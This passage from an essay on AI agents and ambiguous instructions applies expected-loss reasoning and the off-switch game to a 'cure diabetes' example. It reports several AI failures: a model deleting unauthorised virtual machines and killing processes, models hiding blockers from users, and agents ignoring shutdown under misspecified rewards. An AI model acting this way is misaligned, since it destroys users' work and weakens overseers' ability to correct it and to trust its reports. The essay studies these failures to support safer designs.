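If the AI has a 30% chance of misreading and a misreading means a loss of 100, guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. If asking a question means a loss of 2, the AI should ask. If a misreading means a loss of only 5, the expected loss from guessing is 1.5, so the AI should go ahead and report what it assumed. At 30%, the two options are equal when the loss from misreading is about 6.7.

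Reversible steps help because they make L smaller. An AI that moves patients' records to a new heading and keeps the old one can undo the change in an afternoon. If it deletes the old heading, correcting the same misreading may take months of work. An AI that keeps a backup can therefore sometimes proceed without asking.

The AI also has to add up the expected loss over every case that depends on the same reading of a word. Suppose it is sorting 1,000 patient records, and there is a 0.3 chance that it has misread the word. Each misplaced record counts as a loss of 5, and asking a question counts as a loss of 2. If the AI considered each record separately, it would expect to lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and would decide 1,000 times not to ask. But a misreading would misplace every record, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 × 1,000 = 1,500, which a single question would remove.

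Sometimes the principal's answer won't help. If a question has only a 5% chance of producing a useful answer and the possible loss is 100, asking reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is less than the loss from asking. The AI should then look for someone better informed, or choose a step it can undo.

### "Cure diabetes" under the mixed rule

Suppose a research institute adopted the goal "cure diabetes" in 2016, and an AI takes over the work in late 2026. The institute may have meant everyone with high blood glucose. It may instead have meant only people with type 2, who are most of the people with diabetes, or it may have meant everyone whose glucose will eventually harm them. None of these readings includes diabetes insipidus, so the AI can leave it out.

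All three include people with type 2 whose glucose is damaging their health, so the AI can start with them. A good first step would be research on protecting or replacing beta cells, which could also help people with type 1 or type 5, whom the institute may also have meant.

People with the GCK mutation count under the first reading but hardly count under the third. The AI loses little by leaving them out for now, but it should mention them in its report.

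Type 5 is less straightforward because doctors in 2016 would have recorded many of these patients as having type 2, so even an institute that meant only type 2 might have meant to include them. For research records, the AI can label each patient under both the old and new schemes, and remove the labels if the institute dislikes them. A mistake might cost 5, so the AI goes ahead and reports what it has done.

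The AI faces a larger decision when it wants to commit three years of the laboratory's budget to a type 2 drug that would do little for people with type 5. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the institute would want the budget to help people with type 5, and that spending it on the wrong drug would mean a loss of 100. The AI should then ask before it signs any contracts.

The AI should describe type 5 to the institute, explain that the proposed drug probably wouldn't help the people who have it, and ask whether the institute wants to pay for something that would. Asking "What do you mean by diabetes?" would probably get a dictionary answer. The AI could also ask in the same message whether lifelong tablets count as a cure, since it will need to know that too.

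The AI should save the answer and its date beside the original instruction. Otherwise, a model that takes over the work will have only the words "cure diabetes" and may interpret them differently.

### Assistance games

A more general argument for asking comes from the theory of assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In these games, a person and a machine try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn about it from what the person does.

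In 2017 the same researchers analysed a small example called the off-switch game. The machine has thought of an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, the expected values are:

- act at once: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- let the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

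Letting the person decide is never worse than acting at once or not acting, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Suppose an AI thinks that moving the foundation's money to hepatitis E has a 70% chance of being worth 40 to the foundation and a 30% chance of being worth −60. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 on average, while letting the foundation decide is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28. Even though the move looks good on average, the AI should let the foundation decide unless doing so would lose more than 18 in value.

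Deferring has a smaller advantage if the foundation makes mistakes. If it gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, deferring is worth 28 − 46e. That beats acting at once as long as e is below about 39%, so a principal can be wrong fairly often and still be worth asking.

The argument fails if the AI has no doubts. An AI that is certain U is positive expects to gain nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and to lose something if that person sometimes errs. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it no longer has this reason to defer to them, even if what it learned is wrong. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that an AI can also ignore an order to shut down if its programmers wrongly specified which reward functions it considers possible.

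The off-switch game also assumes that the principal already knows what the action is worth. After a split, the principal may not have a view yet. If LaPorte is right about open texture, the foundation's 1985 instruction left hepatitis E undecided, and the foundation's answer today would be a new decision. The AI still has good reason to ask, because the money is the foundation's. But the AI's question could influence the answer, which the game doesn't account for.

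### When the principal can't settle it

A principal may be unreachable because a founder has died or a committee doesn't meet until spring. The AI can look for whoever has authority now, as trustees do when they ask a court for a cy-près order. It can also work out how long to wait. If guessing does 30 units of harm on average and each week of delay does 4, waiting up to seven weeks is worthwhile, provided that the answer then comes. Meanwhile, it can keep working for the patients who are included under every reading of the goal. If nobody ever replies, it has some reason to continue with steps it can undo, but it shouldn't treat silence as permission for steps it can't.

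A principal who is available may still not know the answer, because most boards have never considered whether their disease might be two diseases. The AI can help by describing the patients at stake and the drawbacks of each choice, much as Armstrong proposes giving people a list of candidate goals. It should avoid choosing whom to ask, or how to phrase the question, to get a convenient answer. If the board changes its mind after seeing the list, the AI should record that the goal changed and not claim to have discovered what the old one meant.

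The decision is harder when the principal's wishes differ from the patients'. An insurer might prefer a definition that saves it money, and parents may want a cure for autism that their adult son doesn't want. The principal's right to decide how to spend its own money doesn't entitle it to decide what happens to somebody else's body. An adult patient who can make the decision should be able to refuse treatment, whatever the principal answers. The AI should also include patients' losses in L, or it will see little reason to ask the principal when a mistake would hurt only patients. If it thinks the principal's definition is unfair to patients, it should say so or decline the work instead of secretly pursuing a wider goal.

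A good objection to the sixth rule is that an AI that keeps asking questions is useless. In *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tests for, so at least one developer treats excessive asking as a fault. The AI asks fewer questions under the mixed rule, because it asks only when a mistake would be serious, and because one answer can settle thousands of cases.

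In a theoretical study, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell (2025) examined how often an agent needs to ask a mentor for help when it faces a long series of decisions, any of which could be disastrous. Under certain assumptions, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero. One assumption is that what the agent learns about one case also applies to similar cases. This is most likely to fail when a category splits, since cases that seemed similar may turn out to differ. In 1985, for example, the available tests gave much the same results for people with hepatitis C and hepatitis E.

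The objection I̶ find hardest to answer concerns overconfidence.

An agent that is sure of its reading will not ask, even if the reading is wrong. Suppose it puts its chance of misreading at 1% when the true figure is 30%. If a wrong guess means a loss of 100 and asking means a loss of 2, the agent expects to lose only 1 on average by guessing, so it guesses, and its actual average loss is 30.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case from a simulation of internal use. A user authorised the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and stopped when the user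 objected. In effect, the model pursued the nearest thing to its original target. The mixed rule would have stopped it, because no sensible reading of the instruction included machine 6 and the deletion was hard to undo.

As a partial remedy, a principal can require the AI to ask, however confident it is, whenever an official body has revised the disease category since the date of the instruction and the next step would be hard to reverse. Another partial remedy is to give the instruction to several models separately. If three out of ten include hepatitis E, an AI that puts its chance of error at 1% is probably overconfident. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that learned from the same text may share a mistake.

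### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents cover unclear instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026) is close to the purpose rule. It asks its model Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the goals behind them. When a business that deploys Claude gives it ambiguous or conflicting instructions, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation.

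Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It wants more caution before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also warns Claude against reasoning toward a conclusion because it would let Claude finish some version of the task. An AI would be doing this if it read "cure diabetes" narrowly because the narrow target is easier.

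OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes under the Spec, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It should also weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the extra effort and delay of a question. This is nearly the same calculation as p × L > c, but without the numbers.

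In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also recommends interpreting the Spec by its purpose, using the preamble when it is unclear how to apply the rest. But OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the company's broad goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. An AI could treat a medical foundation's mission statement the same way, using it to interpret "cure hepatitis" but not as permission to start work on malaria.

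A newer model is supposed to behave much as the mixed rule recommends. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and keeps working while it waits. If nobody answers, it makes a sensible assumption, except on consequential decisions, where it keeps waiting. OpenAI is describing its own product, so this is better evidence of what it intended than of what the model does.

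### Whether agents notice and ask

Researchers have begun to test whether agents ask when a task is unclear. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks in a simulated company. Some of the information the models needed was missing or unclear, and they had a tool for asking the user. Each model worked through 100 sessions.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
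|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none asked |

Asking rarely can be reasonable, because some missing details hardly matter. But Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in 100 sessions, which is hard to defend as careful judgement. Asking late is also worrying, because a model that first asks halfway through has already done half its work on a guess. In medicine, it might have enrolled the wrong patients by then. All three models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

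An agent that asks more often also needs to ask about the right things. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that depended on a standing rule the user hadn't stated, which the models could have learned earlier by asking. Without being given the rule, they solved 15.0% to 23.7% of these tasks. When the researchers supplied it, the models solved 82.5% to 96.7%, so most of the failures came from the missing information and not from the difficulty of the work.

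The researchers then forced the agents to ask questions at regular intervals. In the seven models that actively asked questions, only 6.0% to 10.4% of the questions uncovered a rule that mattered later. For four models, the share had been 10.1% to 22.4% when asking was optional. When forced to ask, the models were also worse at applying the rules they had learned. These results are a reason to tie questions to a specific event, such as a revision of the disease's definition, because the event gives the agent something specific to ask about.

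*AM-Bench* (2026) has a full version of each task and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. It judges every version against the same intended result. An instruction that names a disease that has since been split is most like the benchmark's "ambiguous goal", which has several reasonable interpretations.

The designers also point out a weakness in average scores. An agent that succeeds once in three attempts at every task has the same average as one that always succeeds at a third of the tasks and always fails at the rest. The difference matters on a ten-year mission because the first agent may read "cure diabetes" differently each time it starts work, while the second makes consistent mistakes that somebody can find and correct.

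The mixed rule also depends on honest reports, since the AI acts on many small guesses without asking. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that they did about as well as the earlier model on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on unreported obstacles, headed "Blocker Deception".

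An AI could fail to report a split even more easily than a missing file, because the finished task will look complete without any mention of the split. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A principal could similarly require the AI to state in every report which definition it used and how many patients it left out, and have someone check the numbers against the original records.

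None of these experiments tests a category that split after the principal gave the instruction. Zeng and colleagues' tests of revised medical guidelines come closer in subject, but they measured whether models applied a change, not whether they noticed that an old goal had become ambiguous. A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give agents the 1985 hepatitis instruction, a set of patient records and the later literature, and vary how serious a mistake would be. They would record whether each agent mentioned the split, which patients it counted and whether it asked before an irreversible step. Some tasks should involve a disease that has only changed its name, as PCOS did, so that an agent that asks about everything doesn't get a perfect score.
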